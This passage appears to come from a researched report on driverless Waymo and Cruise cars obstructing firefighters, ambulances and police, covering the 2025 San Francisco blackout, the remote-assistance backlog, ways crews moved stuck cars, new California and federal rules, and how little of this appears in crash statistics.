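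The car had behaved correctly up to that point. It had stopped and sent the right question to remote assistance. Waymo had already updated its software so that cars would keep waiting for school buses, but here a person's answer allowed the car to stop waiting.

Markey's office thought the case cast doubt on the companies' assurance that their cars ignore dangerous advice, and it does, at least for advice of this kind. A car can reject a path that leads into a cyclist because its own sensors detect the cyclist. When a car requests help because its own data are inconclusive, it is much harder for the software to reject a false answer. A possible safeguard would be to require a second opinion before a car drives past anything that might be a school bus.

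The office also asked whether the assistant had a US driver's license and whether a slow connection had delivered an outdated picture. Neither problem is a likely explanation, because the assistant was in Michigan, where the lower of Waymo's two latency figures applies, and the bus was standing still with its arms out.

There was no crash, and the Waymo had no passenger to complain. The NTSB could reconstruct the event partly because the school bus had cameras that record passing vehicles. Fire hoses have no cameras, so a record of a similar mistake at a fire would depend on a firefighter noticing it and having time to write it down.

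### The blackout of 20 December 2025

On the afternoon of Saturday, December 20, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the local utility's customers in the city, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote assistant that it is safe to go.

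Firefighters encountered their first stopped Waymo of the outage when they reached the substation at 2:20 p.m. It was blocking traffic, and they had to spend time moving it before more engines could get in. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency wrote with the city's emergency departments, records two more encounters that evening. A disabled Waymo near Natoma and 7th Streets delayed an ambulance's arrival by 40 minutes. Another fully blocked Grant Avenue and delayed a crew on its way to a working fire. A dispatcher called Waymo about that car at 5:43 p.m. and was still on hold ten minutes later.

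In its filing to the CPUC, Waymo wrote that it had detected some dark traffic signals as early as noon and that its cars had no notable trouble with them for several hours. At about 5 p.m., confirmation requests rose far above their usual volume. Assistants took longer to answer, and some cars waited at dark intersections for a reply. Fortune reported that videos on social media showed cars stopped in the middle of intersections and that a Mission District resident described five Waymos crowding the intersection outside his apartment. Waymo suspended rides at about 5:55 p.m. and resumed most service the next day.

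Mayor Daniel Lurie said he had called Waymo's chief executive after hearing that its cars were blocking emergency vehicles, and had asked for the cars to come off the road immediately, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). But the city received the most reports between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended rides. Cars that were already out still had to find somewhere to park or cross more dark intersections on the way to a depot.

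At a CPUC conference on 9 January, Waymo's lawyer declined to give the number of stalled vehicles, citing trade secrets (Axios, *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*, 2026). The company released the figures three weeks later. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymos drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. After more than 96% of those stops, the car drove on by itself. Someone had to retrieve the car in the remaining cases, which the city calculated could number as many as 64.

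Waymo cautioned that the 1,593 stops were not all at dark signals and included ordinary traffic delays and congestion from the blackout. The city identified 42 reported incidents involving robotaxis between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday, but its count is incomplete because staff were too busy to record everything. They documented moving at least four immobilized cars, while Waymo knew of only two. Seven of the city's incidents involved blocked Muni vehicles, one of which was delayed 41 minutes. Between about 3 and 8 p.m., 911 dispatchers spent 2 hours and 36 minutes on calls to Waymo's hotline, mostly on hold, according to the city.

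Outside experts first suspected that the blackout had knocked out cellular service and cut the cars off from their remote staff. Smith listed that possibility and two others: the cars might have rejected the advice they received, or Waymo might have handled a flood of requests badly. Waymo's explanation fits the last of these. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) describes a "concentrated spike" in requests and a backlog, although its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

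Waymo adopted the confirmation rule as a precaution during its early deployment. When one car requests confirmation at a broken traffic light, answering takes an assistant a few seconds. In a blackout, hundreds of cars send the same request at once, and a pool of assistants that is large enough on most days can fall behind in minutes.

Waymo can now mark an area as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests about dark signals. A sudden rise in these requests now also triggers an internal alert so that staff can respond sooner. Both changes should help in another power outage but would do less after an earthquake, when cars might need help with rubble, closed bridges and crowds in the road.

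That was Philip Koopman's main worry. He told Fortune that the failure did not seem to lie in the cars' software and called it an "operational management failure", because the company could not help so many cars at once. He thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the cars began having problems. Waymo's timeline supports him, since almost an hour passed between the surge in requests and the suspension. But the software also contributed, because it made cars wait at intersections for permission, and Waymo's remedy included changing that.

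Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, told Markey that it monitors how busy its assistants are in real time and can add staff, shift work to another center or reduce the number of robotaxis available. This would meet part of Koopman's objection.

### A queue with invented numbers

A simple calculation shows how quickly a pool of assistants can fall behind. It uses a fleet size close to the 829 cars in the blackout, and the 70 assistants Waymo reported two months later. The other inputs are invented.

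Suppose a fleet has 800 cars, and each drives for three minutes after getting an answer before it needs another. If an assistant takes 30 seconds to answer, 70 assistants can handle 140 requests a minute, so 140 cars start moving again each minute. Since each drives for three minutes, 3 × 140 = 420 cars are moving at any time. The other 380, about 47% of the fleet, are standing still. Assistants are helping 70 of them, and 310 are waiting in the queue.

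Each stop lasts 380 ÷ 140, or about 2.7 minutes, even though the answer takes only half a minute. Every stop would exceed the two-minute threshold in Waymo's blackout figures.

The same assistants could just keep up with 490 cars, because 420 would be moving and 70 would be getting answers. Every additional car joins the queue, so taking 310 cars off the road would clear it, which is why an early suspension helps so much. Raising the number of assistants to 115, cutting the answer time to 15 seconds, or having the cars ask half as often would also work. A fleet of 1,200 with no other changes would have 780 cars standing still, or 65%.

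Real requests arrive irregularly, so some cars would wait even below the limit. The example also leaves out cars that resolve their own requests, and it treats all 70 assistants as available to San Francisco, although they serve every Waymo city.

The example is also busier than the actual blackout. Its assistants would answer 8,400 requests in one hour, while Waymo's cars crossed a little over 7,000 dark signals on the whole of that Saturday. Unless cars sent several requests at each signal, the real backlog must have formed while assistants were answering fewer requests per hour than in the example. They may have needed more than 30 seconds per request, or too few may have been free and certified for that type of request. Waymo has not published the data needed to determine this.

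### North Beach, August 2023

A similar but smaller jam had occurred in San Francisco more than two years before the blackout. At about 11 p.m. on Friday, 11 August 2023, the day after the commission's vote, a group of Cruise cars stopped with their hazard lights on in North Beach, a nightlife district with narrow streets. Counts range from at least six to about ten cars. Drivers behind them waited roughly 15 minutes, according to The Truth About Cars' *San Francisco Traffic Stands Still After Cruise AVs Stall in North Beach*, which cites the Los Angeles Times.

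Cruise blamed "wireless connectivity issues". Outside Lands, a large music festival, was under way in Golden Gate Park, and police confirmed that the crowd had caused problems with cell service, according to the San Francisco Chronicle's *Cruise blames Outside Lands for driverless car traffic fiasco in San Francisco* (2023). Several more Cruise cars stalled near the park that weekend. But the park is several miles from North Beach, as Fortune pointed out, so it is less clear why the festival would have affected cars there.

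SFist's *Cruise's Robo Traffic Jam* (2023) reproduces a post by someone who had heard on a radio scanner that all of Cruise's agents were busy, so North Beach would have to wait. A social media post is weak evidence, but Waymo later acknowledged having the same problem in the blackout. Five days after the jam, Cruise changed its explanation and said that pedestrians had intentionally interfered with the cars, according to KTVU's *Outside Lands not to blame* (2023).

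All of these causes could have contributed. When people block several cars at once, each car sends a request, and a poor connection makes each request take longer. An observer on the sidewalk would have seen the same row of blinking cars whatever the cause, but Cruise's logs would have recorded when each car sent its request, whether the connection held and when someone answered.

The remedy depends on the cause. More assistants would shorten a queue but would not help a car that has lost its connection, which has to move out of the way on its own. Waymo told Markey that its cars can keep driving without a connection until they find an appropriate place to pull over. Markey's office replied in its report that this assumes a car can get off the road without advice. On a narrow street lined with parked cars, there may be no space to pull into.

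## Clearing a stopped car and keeping others away

In 2023, San Francisco firefighters had no standard way to move a robotaxi that was in their way. They knocked on its windows, shouted, phoned the company and improvised, and often they just waited. The companies and the authorities have since tried several remedies. Letting police and firefighters drive the cars themselves has the best evidence behind it, but city officials complain that this turns emergency crews into a towing service.

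### Knocks, chocks and a traffic cone

Crews usually started by trying to get a window open so they could talk to the company's staff through the car's intercom. On Mission Street on 29 March 2023, a Cruise car stopped about 8 feet behind Engine 32, then moved 5 feet closer. The officer knocked, and the window took several minutes to roll down. On Pine Street in April, Truck 5's crew prodded a Cruise car and pounded on its windows before one opened. The person on the line apologized for the "inconvenience." The officer replied that it could have been a matter of life and death if someone had needed the truck for a rescue.

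Sometimes nobody answered. After the Waymo on Palou Avenue finally pulled over in March, the battalion chief knocked repeatedly to report that it was malfunctioning. When he gave up and stepped away, the car immediately drove off.

Talking to remote staff worked in some cases. The three passengers in the Cruise car that froze on Fillmore Street could not control it. An officer explained over the intercom what the crew needed, and remote staff guided the car past the fire vehicles.

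Crews also tried to hold cars still with wheel chocks. On 20 April, a chock held a Cruise car in place on Sacramento Street, but this left the car in the middle of a fire scene. The officer had to get Cruise's emergency number from another captain, then stop traffic while an operator backed the car out. Two months later, a Waymo drove over a chock on Haight Street.

At Station 5 on 28 July, a firefighter put a traffic cone on the hood of a Cruise car that had driven up to a parked ladder truck. Cruise's representative suggested taking the cone off so that the company could move the car remotely, which implies that the car would not move with the cone there. The officer left the cone on until an employee arrived.

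A report about Vermont Street describes the oddest method. On 31 May, a Cruise car named Carnation crept to within about 3 feet of Engine 29 there. Following instructions that crews had received, the officer moved a rectangular device, probably a sensor, mounted where the passenger-side mirror normally goes. This apparently triggered the car's collision response. The car stopped for a moment, and its four screens displayed a message that Carnation had reported a collision. But it then moved to within 18 inches of the engine's bumper, turned into the opposing lane and parked beside the engine. The doors were locked and nobody spoke over the intercom. A few minutes later the message disappeared and the car drove away.

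In July, a San Francisco Fire Department crew on 9th Avenue tried to stop a Cruise car that was moving back and forth to find a way through, but nothing worked. The crew eventually moved its people, equipment and patient away from the car.

### The broken window

The best-known attempt to stop a car was on 22 January 2023, when a driverless Cruise car headed toward firefighters and their hoses at a fire in the 1300 block of Hayes Street. According to Mission Local, a firefighter smashed a window after having, by their own written account, "yelled at it twice to stop, banging my fist on the hood."

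The city's protest to the state, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, likewise credits the broken window with stopping the car.

Cruise disagreed. Templeton (2023), in *San Francisco Fire Dept. Decided They Should Smash The Window*, reports the company's position that the car had tried to pull over, then stopped, and behaved as expected. If so, the firefighter broke the window of a car that had already stopped.

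Both accounts could be partly true. Several cars in the fire department's file stopped and then crept forward again, and a person standing beside a hose cannot tell whether a stopped car will move again. Cruise's logs would show when the car stopped and when the window broke. Without them, it is unclear whether breaking the window triggered the same collision response as on Vermont Street or whether the car would have stayed still anyway.

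The case raised Templeton's question of whether a car that stops and waits for rescue is a serious safety problem or a temporary problem with a new technology. That depends a lot on how long the rescue takes.

### Waiting times

The table lists the San Francisco Fire Department file's clearest estimates of how long a car stayed in the way, all from 2023. For Laguna and Sacramento Streets, the officers counted only from when they reached the company.

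| Minutes | Date and place | Company | How the stop ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 21 March, Palou Avenue | Waymo | Car pulled over |
| Over 2 | 5 June, Station 2 | Waymo | Car moved while an officer inside it talked to the company |
| 5 | 24 January, Laguna Street | Cruise | Company moved the car remotely |
| 5 | 26 July, Minna Street | Cruise | Car moved to the side |
| 5 | 11 August, 24th Street | Cruise | Company backed the car out |
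| 6 | 30 May, Noe Street | Waymo | Car turned around before roadside help came |
| 6 | 15 August, 24th Street | Cruise | Officer did not say |
| Over 8 | 7 June, Station 2 | Waymo | Car moved in manual mode |
| 8 to 10 | 20 April, Sacramento Street | Cruise | Company backed the car out |
| 10 | 18 April, Howard Street | Cruise | Car drove off |
| 10 | 22 June, Collingwood Street | Waymo | Officer did not say |
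| 10 | 15 July, 9th Avenue | Cruise | Car found a driveway and parked |
| Over 10 | 19 June, 17th Street | Cruise | Ladder truck made room for the engine to get out |
| 17 | 28 July, Station 5 | Cruise | Employee came to move the car |
| 20 | 6 May, Bush Street | Cruise | Car drove off |
| 30 | 26 July, Balboa Street | Cruise | Car drove off |
| 45 | 21 August, Silver Avenue | Cruise | Technician came to help remove the car |

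Ten of the 17 stops lasted eight minutes or more. The typical stop was probably shorter, since a crew is more likely to report a car that stayed for half an hour than one that left after thirty seconds. Most of the durations are also estimates by people who were busy with other work.

In seven cases, the car left and the officer mentioned no help, though remote staff may have been helping unseen in some of them. These include the stops of 20 and 30 minutes. On Bush Street, the car narrowly missed a firefighter as it left.

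The table omits the longest wait for a company employee because the crew did not stay for it. On 27 July, Engine 40's crew found a Cruise car behind them on the way to a working fire on 19th Avenue. The street has three lanes there, so they backed the engine around the car. The engine's driver later told the officer that a Cruise representative had arrived in about an hour.

### Who may drive the car

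In five reports, company staff said they could not move a car or would not let anyone else move it. Four of these cars were Waymos.

On 29 April, Engine 44 came to check on a passenger who had fallen asleep in a Waymo on Tioga Road. He woke up, refused medical attention and left. The empty car was still blocking a narrow street, so a firefighter got into the driver's seat. Waymo's representative refused to grant access and said a technician would have to come. A superior called it "very concerning" that the department could not take over the cars.

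Ten days later, when a Waymo kept Truck 5 from backing into its station, the remote attendant could not reverse the car and told the officer that he could not move it either. The window began to close while the officer was still leaning through it. Waymo staff also told crews on Noe Street in May and Falmouth Street in June that they could not move the cars remotely.

The Cruise case happened right outside one of the company's parking lots. After a fire on 17th Street on 19 June, a Cruise car and a ladder truck boxed in Engine 29. Cruise technicians at the lot said someone from the main campus had to come and move the car. More than ten minutes later, nobody had arrived, and the ladder truck backed up a couple of feet to let the engine out.

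Waymo's practice changed around this time. On 7 June, the car at Station 2 went into manual mode after a wait of more than eight minutes. On 5 August, firefighters got into a Waymo stopped between them and a burning car at the Legion of Honor, switched it to manual mode and drove it out of the way. The officer recorded a company response time of 25 minutes. If the crew had had to wait for Waymo's staff, the car might have stayed there for most of that time.

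On 14 August, police tried to take control of stopped Cruise cars at 7th and Harrison but failed.

By 2026, the procedure had become faster. Early on Sunday, 1 March, a Waymo picking up a passenger near a mass shooting in Austin tried to make a U-turn and stopped sideways across the road, in front of an ambulance. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) reconstructs what followed from a bystander's video. About 30 seconds into the video, a police officer arrived and scanned a QR code on the car to reach Waymo's specialists. He was inside the car about 30 seconds later, then took nearly a minute to disengage the driving system and drive into a parking garage. Waymo said the whole episode lasted under three minutes.

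So about a minute and a half passed between scanning the code and clearing the road, compared with more than eight minutes at Station 2. This is good evidence that manual access helps. But the ambulance crew had already looked for another route, and the method took up an officer's time at a mass shooting. Police said the blockage had no serious consequences. Cooper Lohr of the consumer group Consumer Reports argued that a system that can't handle sirens and flashing lights in a crisis should come off the road until the company proves it can.

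### "Default roadside assistance"

In August 2025, a Waymo stopped because of a roadside fire on Interstate 280 at Redwood City, south of San Francisco. The highway patrol had turned the other traffic around. A Waymo employee called 911 and told the dispatcher that "our car is not able to turn around," according to The Verge's *In a pinch, Waymo relies on cops and firefighters* (2026). The employee wanted officers to drive the car away and find transport for its passenger. An officer drove it to a parking lot about 30 minutes after the call, according to Blasting News' *Waymo* (2026).

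Two years earlier, Waymo had refused to let a firefighter move one of its cars. Now it was asking the police to do so.

TechCrunch's *Waymo relies on firefighters and police to bail out stuck robotaxis*, the original report on the Redwood City call, identifies at least six such cases, some at crime scenes. Waymo has its own roadside team and contracts with local towing companies, but Blasting News reports that Waymo declined to say how often they go out, so there is no way to calculate what share of stuck cars the police end up moving.

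The day after the Austin shooting, San Francisco held a public hearing about the December blackout. Mary Ellen Carroll, the city's emergency management director, testified that responders who had to move the cars were becoming "a default roadside assistance for these vehicles," and said she did not think that was tenable.

Futurism's *Emergency Responders Say They're Now Unpaid "Roadside Assistance" for Confused Waymos* describes the exchange that followed. Supervisor Bilal Mahmood asked what Waymo was doing to free up responders in a crisis. Sam Cooper, a Waymo incident specialist, replied that the company had helped train 1,000 responders in San Francisco through an online program. Mahmood objected that Waymo still seemed to expect emergency crews to do the work and was only offering to train them to do it better.

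Waymo answered that emergency workers had asked for manual access. The company said that it did "not seek to make it the default" and preferred its cars to leave the lane by themselves. San Francisco, at least, had asked for manual access in 2023. But the city had also asked for cars that kept away from emergency scenes, and it surely wanted manual access for when they failed to.

Mahmood's objection seems right to me as a description of the incentives, if not of Waymo's motives.

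 911 costs Waymo nothing, while a larger roadside team would cost it money every day.

### Training and hotlines

Responder training covers how to recognize a robotaxi, contact its company and take control of the vehicle. Waymo began with a video and sessions for dozens of police and fire departments, according to MADD, an anti-drunk-driving charity. By March 2026 the company said it had trained more than 30,000 responders worldwide. The Texas A&M Transportation Institute led a separate project that produced a responders' guide to automated vehicles in general.

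A general guide has limits because the companies' vehicles and procedures differ. Police officials from Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco raised this problem with PERF, a police research organization. An officer who knows how to get into a Waymo may not know how to get into another company's car.

The Austin officer followed the protocol in Waymo's guide, so training probably saved time there. The total of 30,000 is weaker evidence because it counts people who took a course, and Waymo has not published how much faster trained crews clear a car. Training also doesn't prevent the car from blocking the road.

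Hotlines have a mixed record. At Station 5 in July 2023, the call to Cruise took five minutes. During the blackout, one of Carroll's staff spent nearly an hour on hold with Waymo. Waymo has since said it can bring in extra staff during a crisis, but it gave no numbers.

Reaching a remote worker quickly is not always enough to clear a stopped car. OECD's *Waymo Robotaxi Blocks Emergency Crews During Deadly Dallas Explosion* (2026) describes a Waymo that blocked crews for more than three minutes at a fatal gas explosion while a remote worker asked for an officer's identification. The entry is a short, automatically generated summary, so its details may not be accurate. A company has good reason to check who wants to drive its car away, but it could do most of that checking in advance, for example by giving each department a code.

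### Sending the fleet a warning

Keeping a robotaxi away from a fire is better than removing it afterward. By October 2023, San Francisco's emergency management department was sending the companies electronic notices of active firefighting scenes, each with a location and a distance to stay away, according to SFCTA. A company can use such a notice to close the area on its cars' maps and send them around it, so the cars don't have to recognize a hose or a line of tape there.

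The notice has to arrive early, though. If a car's route changes two minutes after the first engine arrives, a car that was 0.8 miles away and traveling at 25 mph could already be at the fire. Cars inside the closed area are harder to deal with, since the way out may lead past the engines.

The notices also covered only firefighting. Most of the 68 incidents in the fire department's file happened away from fires, including at station doors, on the way to calls, and around medical emergencies and crashes. A notice about a fire would not have helped with any of those, or with a shooting.

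Cruise and Waymo told the city in 2023 that they were also improving their software. That October, SFCTA said it was too early to know whether any of these changes would prevent interference. No before-and-after count has since shown whether they do. A fair test would compare how often cars entered scenes with and without a notice, and measure how long each notice took to reach the cars.

### New state rules

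Until July 2026, California police had no way to ticket a car without a driver. When officers at a drunk-driving checkpoint in San Bruno saw a Waymo make an illegal U-turn, they stopped it and contacted the company, but could do little else. SlashGear's *Even A Driverless Waymo Car Can Get Stopped At A DUI Checkpoint* explains that a new state law, Assembly Bill 1777, lets officers send the manufacturer a notice of a traffic violation. The law also requires a two-way communication system in each car and a dedicated phone line for emergency officials.

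Cruise and Waymo cars already had intercoms in 2023, and both companies had staff whom crews could call. The law requires companies to provide both. That should help with newer companies, but the fire department's file suggests the bigger problem was how long staff took to answer and what they could do once they answered.

Texas also tightened its rules after robotaxis blocked emergency crews. EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) reports that companies there will need a license and an emergency response plan.

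### NHTSA's letter of July 2026

According to WIRED's *Emergency First Responders Say Waymos Are Getting Worse*, a fire official called the cars "a safety issue for our crews as well as the victims" at the private meeting in spring 2026 where Carroll told NHTSA about "backsliding." On 8 July, NHTSA (2026) wrote to driverless car developers that it had found "a clear pattern" of interference over the previous several months. Cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to recognize and respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones.

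Jonathan Morrison, the agency's administrator, called this a "functional insufficiency," a safety engineering term for a system that isn't good enough for the situations it encounters, even when nothing has broken. He also rejected the idea that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases." San Francisco's record supports him, since its firefighters reported 19 incidents in the first three weeks of August 2023.

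Morrison told the companies to focus their resources on the problem immediately and promised to schedule meetings by the end of the month to hear their solutions. His letter sets no deadline for a fix, though some headlines reported one. It also names no company, gives no count of incidents and sets no standard for how quickly a car must get out of the way. NHTSA did threaten to use its enforcement powers against developers that don't address significant safety problems.

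The agency was easing other rules for the industry at the same time. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers*, the announcement accompanying the letter, mentions work on national performance standards and new safety guidance but does not say whether either will cover emergency scenes.

On 6 November, four months after California's law took effect, a Waymo tried to pass the highway patrol's traffic break on Interstate 280. According to Potter's *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*, the highway patrol said it had not been in contact with Waymo before or after the incident. No one reported a citation.

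## Why most of these events are missing from crash statistics

The Waymo that tried to pass the highway patrol on Interstate 280 hit nothing, so there was no crash to report. Of the 68 incidents in the fire department's file, one clearly meets the federal definition of a crash and three more might. Until the end of 2024, no regulator routinely required the companies to describe the other 64.

### What the companies had to report

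In 2021 NHTSA issued its Standing General Order, which requires companies to report certain crashes of automated vehicles. The order defines a crash as an impact with another road user or with property that causes, or allegedly causes, damage or injury. Companies must report a crash only if the driving system was on at some point in the 30 seconds before it.

The definition also covers a car whose driving contributes, or allegedly contributes, to another vehicle's collision, even if nothing touches the car. A robotaxi that stops in front of a fire engine could therefore be part of a reportable crash if the engine hits something while going around it, but not if the engine only arrives late.

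The California Public Utilities Commission's *Decision Adopting New Data Reporting Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles Deployment* (2024) compares the two collision forms California used. The DMV's form for automated vehicles, OL-316, includes a narrative and applied to any collision with damage or injury, but only in the testing program. The general form, SR-1, applied to both testing and commercial service, but it has no narrative and covers collisions without an injury only if the damage exceeds $1,000. So when a company moved from testing to selling rides, the state received less detail about its crashes.

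The DMV also collected disengagement reports, which companies filed when a car's automated mode was switched off during testing. Cars in commercial service were exempt. Even without that exemption, the reports would have been a poor record of unplanned stops, because a car can sit in front of a fire station with its driving system still on.

Robotaxi companies reported to the CPUC every quarter. Those selling rides gave data on individual trips, but only totals for collisions, citations and complaints. A complaint about a blocked fire engine could be counted without any account of what had happened. Companies giving free rides under the pilot program reported less, mainly mileage, occupancy and waiting times. Neither group had to give details of stops without a collision.

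When San Francisco challenged the August 2023 approvals, it complained in its *Application for Rehearing of Resolution TL-19145* that the commission had let Cruise expand without requiring any data on street incidents.

On 19 September 2023, Representatives Nancy Pelosi and Kevin Mullin, who represent San Francisco and part of the peninsula to its south, took up the complaint in a letter to Ann Carlson, then NHTSA's acting head. They asked the agency to collect data on blocked lanes, interference with emergency crews, and cars that staff had to retrieve. They also asked how the cars responded when traffic signals or cell networks failed. The blackout that left Waymos waiting at dark intersections came two years later.

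Bay Area lawmakers argued that no state or federal regulator had enough data to judge how safe the cars were overall, according to *Bay Area Lawmakers Want Cruise and Waymo To Turn Over Safety Data* (2023), from Rep. Kevin Mullin's office. Waymo replied that it already went beyond the reporting requirements and had hit no pedestrian or cyclist in its first million driverless miles. Cruise said that it followed the rules and reported more than is reported for most vehicles on the road. Both replies may have been accurate, but the lawmakers had asked about events that the reporting rules left out.

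### What they report now

NHTSA amended its order in June 2025. Companies now have five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes, and they have to report a collision that causes only minor property damage only if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000. The order still covers only crashes. That may be one reason NHTSA's July 2026 letter described a pattern of interference at emergency scenes but gave no count.

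In November 2024 the California Public Utilities Commission created a category called a "stoppage event", which covers a car that stops for at least a set time and cannot proceed without outside assistance, including remote assistance. Companies must describe each stop of two minutes or more during passenger service. They report stops of 30 seconds or more only as fleet totals and averages.

For each two-minute stop, the company must report the time, the exact location, how the stop ended and, if staff had to come, when they set out and arrived. It must also say whether the car was blocking a fire station or responders on a Code 3 run, or was standing inside an emergency scene. Several of these details are missing from the fire department's forms.

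Collection began on 1 January 2025, with the first reports due on 1 May. For the first three months, companies selling rides reported every stop of two minutes or more, whether or not the car needed help. The full definition has applied since 1 April 2025. It also covers free pilot services that give more than 300 rides in a quarter.

The rule came out of a dispute over how much data to collect. Commission staff had proposed requiring a report, with a narrative, each time a car reached a minimal risk condition. San Francisco thought data on every request for remote assistance could be useful, and wanted the companies to report past stops as well. Cruise, Waymo and Zoox wanted to report only stops where someone had to retrieve the car in person. The commission's compromise is a big improvement on quarterly totals, but it still leaves out a lot.

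The fire department's file has usable estimates of waiting time for 17 stops, 16 of which lasted two minutes or more. In six of those, the officer mentioned no help. If the cars left unaided, those six stops would not count, including one of 20 minutes and one of 30. Only the companies know whether a remote assistant was involved.

Another exclusion could matter even more at a fire. The commission does not treat a car as stopped while it is yielding to another road user, so a company could argue that a robotaxi standing behind a parked fire engine is yielding to it. The decision partly addresses this by counting time from the initial stop, even if that stop was routine, but someone still has to decide when the car was no longer yielding and had become stuck.

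The California DMV adopted its own rules on 28 April 2026. Its announcement, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), lists new reports on system failures, immobilized vehicles and hard braking. Some provisions took effect at once and others were to follow over the next few months, but the announcement gives no separate start date for these reports.

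The system-failure reports replace disengagement reports. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) explains that the old reports mixed routine and precautionary interventions with real faults and gave little insight into safety. The new reports cover only cases where a test driver takes over because a malfunction keeps the system from driving reliably, so they don't apply to a robotaxi with nobody at the wheel.

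Immobilization reports apply only to driverless cars. The definition of an immobilization refers to "manual intervention", which includes a person getting in and driving the car away. If an immobilization requires such an intervention, the DMV would not count a car that remote staff free with advice, although the CPUC still could. SFCTA (2025) supported the DMV's proposal but thought the reporting requirements did "not go far enough".

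These reports can now affect permits. California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, the adopted rules for commercial service, requires a company applying for its first permit to submit a record of its driverless cars' immobilizations from the previous 12 months. The rules set no maximum number of immobilizations, but in 2023 a company could apply without submitting this record at all.

### Five incidents under the rules

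Two collisions in August 2023 show how crash statistics can depend on which vehicle makes contact. At about 6:10 p.m. on 16 August, Rescue Squad 1 was responding to a crash on the Bay Bridge and driving through heavy traffic at 2nd and Bryant Streets. A Waymo stopped in front of it and did not move, leaving room to pass only on the right. As the squad pulled around, an SUV came up in its blind spot. The officer told his driver to stop, but too late to avoid a collision.

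The collision damaged the SUV's fender and bumper. The squad was unharmed, and the empty Waymo turned onto 2nd Street and drove away. According to the San Francisco Fire Department form, nobody contacted Waymo.

The next night, a Cruise car and a fire truck on an emergency call collided at Turk and Polk Streets, injuring the car's passenger. Cruise said that its car had a green light and had braked, and that the truck was in the oncoming lane to get around traffic at a red light. The crash was reportable regardless of who was at fault. *Driverless AV Experience in San Francisco* (Velez, 2023) lists another crash the same day, with a private car at 26th and Mission Streets.

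The table applies the written definitions to these two incidents and three described earlier, so it shows what the companies should have reported, not what they did. The last column applies the 2025 rule to events that came before it, assuming each car was in passenger service.

| Incident in 2023 | NHTSA's order at the time | State collision forms at the time | CPUC stoppage rule since April 2025 |
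|---|---|---|---|
| 21 March, Clay Street wire | Doubtful: contact, but no recorded damage | Doubtful, for the same reason | Yes: employees had to free the cars |
| 9 May, hose at Station 2 | Yes: several thousand dollars of damage, by a superior's estimate | Yes, if the estimate is right | Doubtful: length of stop unknown |
| 14 August, 7th and Harrison | No: the Cruise cars hit nothing | No | Doubtful: the cars may have been yielding or left unaided |
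| 16 August, squad and SUV | Doubtful: the Waymo may have contributed | Probably not for Waymo | Doubtful: length of stop unknown |
| 17 August, Cruise car and fire truck | Yes | Yes | Probably, if the car needed help to leave |

The squad's collision is the hardest to classify. The officer's account amounts to an allegation that the Waymo contributed, which is enough under the order. But a company's duty to report begins when it learns of a crash. Waymo's car had driven away, and the allegation was in an internal fire department form, so Waymo might not have known there was anything to report.

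The bus collision at 7th and Harrison belongs in ordinary crash statistics, but the stopped Cruise cars don't, because the order applies when a car contributes to an impact, not when it contributes only to a delay afterward.

Of the 68 incidents, only the one involving the hose at Station 2 clearly meets the federal definition. Three others are doubtful: Clay Street, the squad's collision, and the night in June when Engine 18 backed into a parked car and its officer blamed a distracting Cruise car. In several other incidents a car touched a hose or a wheel chock, but officers recorded no damage. Even with perfect reporting, crash data would therefore include about one to four of the 68 incidents, or 1 to 6%.

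The file is also missing a crash. It has no form for the fire truck collision of 17 August, which belongs in the crash data, so neither record can replace the other.

### Incidents per mile

Totals are hard to interpret without knowing how far the cars drove, and the city published several conflicting mileage figures. In early September 2023, Velez put driverless mileage in San Francisco at 3 million miles for Cruise and 1 million for Waymo. Seven weeks later, SFCTA cited press reports of 5 million miles for each company.

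Driving during the 48 days between the two figures can't explain the difference. The companies would have had to drive another 6 million miles, or about 250 miles per car per day for a fleet of 500, after Cruise had agreed to halve its fleet. At least one of the figures must be wrong or count something else, such as miles driven with a safety driver or in other cities.

The commission's decision gives a third, much narrower figure of about 672,000 miles, which is the driverless passenger service that companies reported for June to August 2023. The fire department's file ends on 21 August, 82 days into that 92-day period, so the matching share is about 600,000 miles. The table divides each count by the available mileage.

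| Events | Miles | Events per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| 68 fire department incidents, April 2022 to 21 August 2023 | 4 million | 17 |
| The same 68 | 10 million | 7 |
| 40 fire department incidents, 1 June to 21 August 2023 | 0.6 million in passenger service | 67 |
| About 600 interference incidents of all kinds, to early September 2023 | 4 million | 150 |
| The same 600 | 10 million | 60 |

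The rate of 67 per million miles is almost certainly too high, because it counts incidents involving cars that were not in passenger service but leaves out those cars' mileage. The rate of 7 is probably too low, because some of the 10 million miles it uses were driven after the file ends. The most reasonable estimate for reported interference with fire crews is about 17 per million miles, or one incident every 59,000 miles. The true rate would be higher if many incidents went unreported, as the department believed.

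The fire department recorded three incidents in the year to November 2022, and the city's figure for that year is 7 million miles. That would give 0.4 incidents per million miles, but the rate isn't useful here because safety drivers were probably present for most of that distance.

These data are not a sound basis for ranking the two companies, because the choice of mileage changes which one looks worse. With Velez's figures, Cruise has 15 fire department incidents per million miles and Waymo has 21. With 5 million miles each, Cruise has 9 and Waymo has 4.

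### Why an injury rate does not cancel them out

Waymo's crash record looks much better than that of human drivers. In a December 2023 study, the company's researchers counted 0.41 crashes with a reported injury per million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles. They estimated 2.78 for human drivers in the same places. Over the study's 7.1 million miles, that is three injury crashes, compared with about 20 for human drivers. Waymo's later figures, which cover far more driving, still show a reduction of around 80%.

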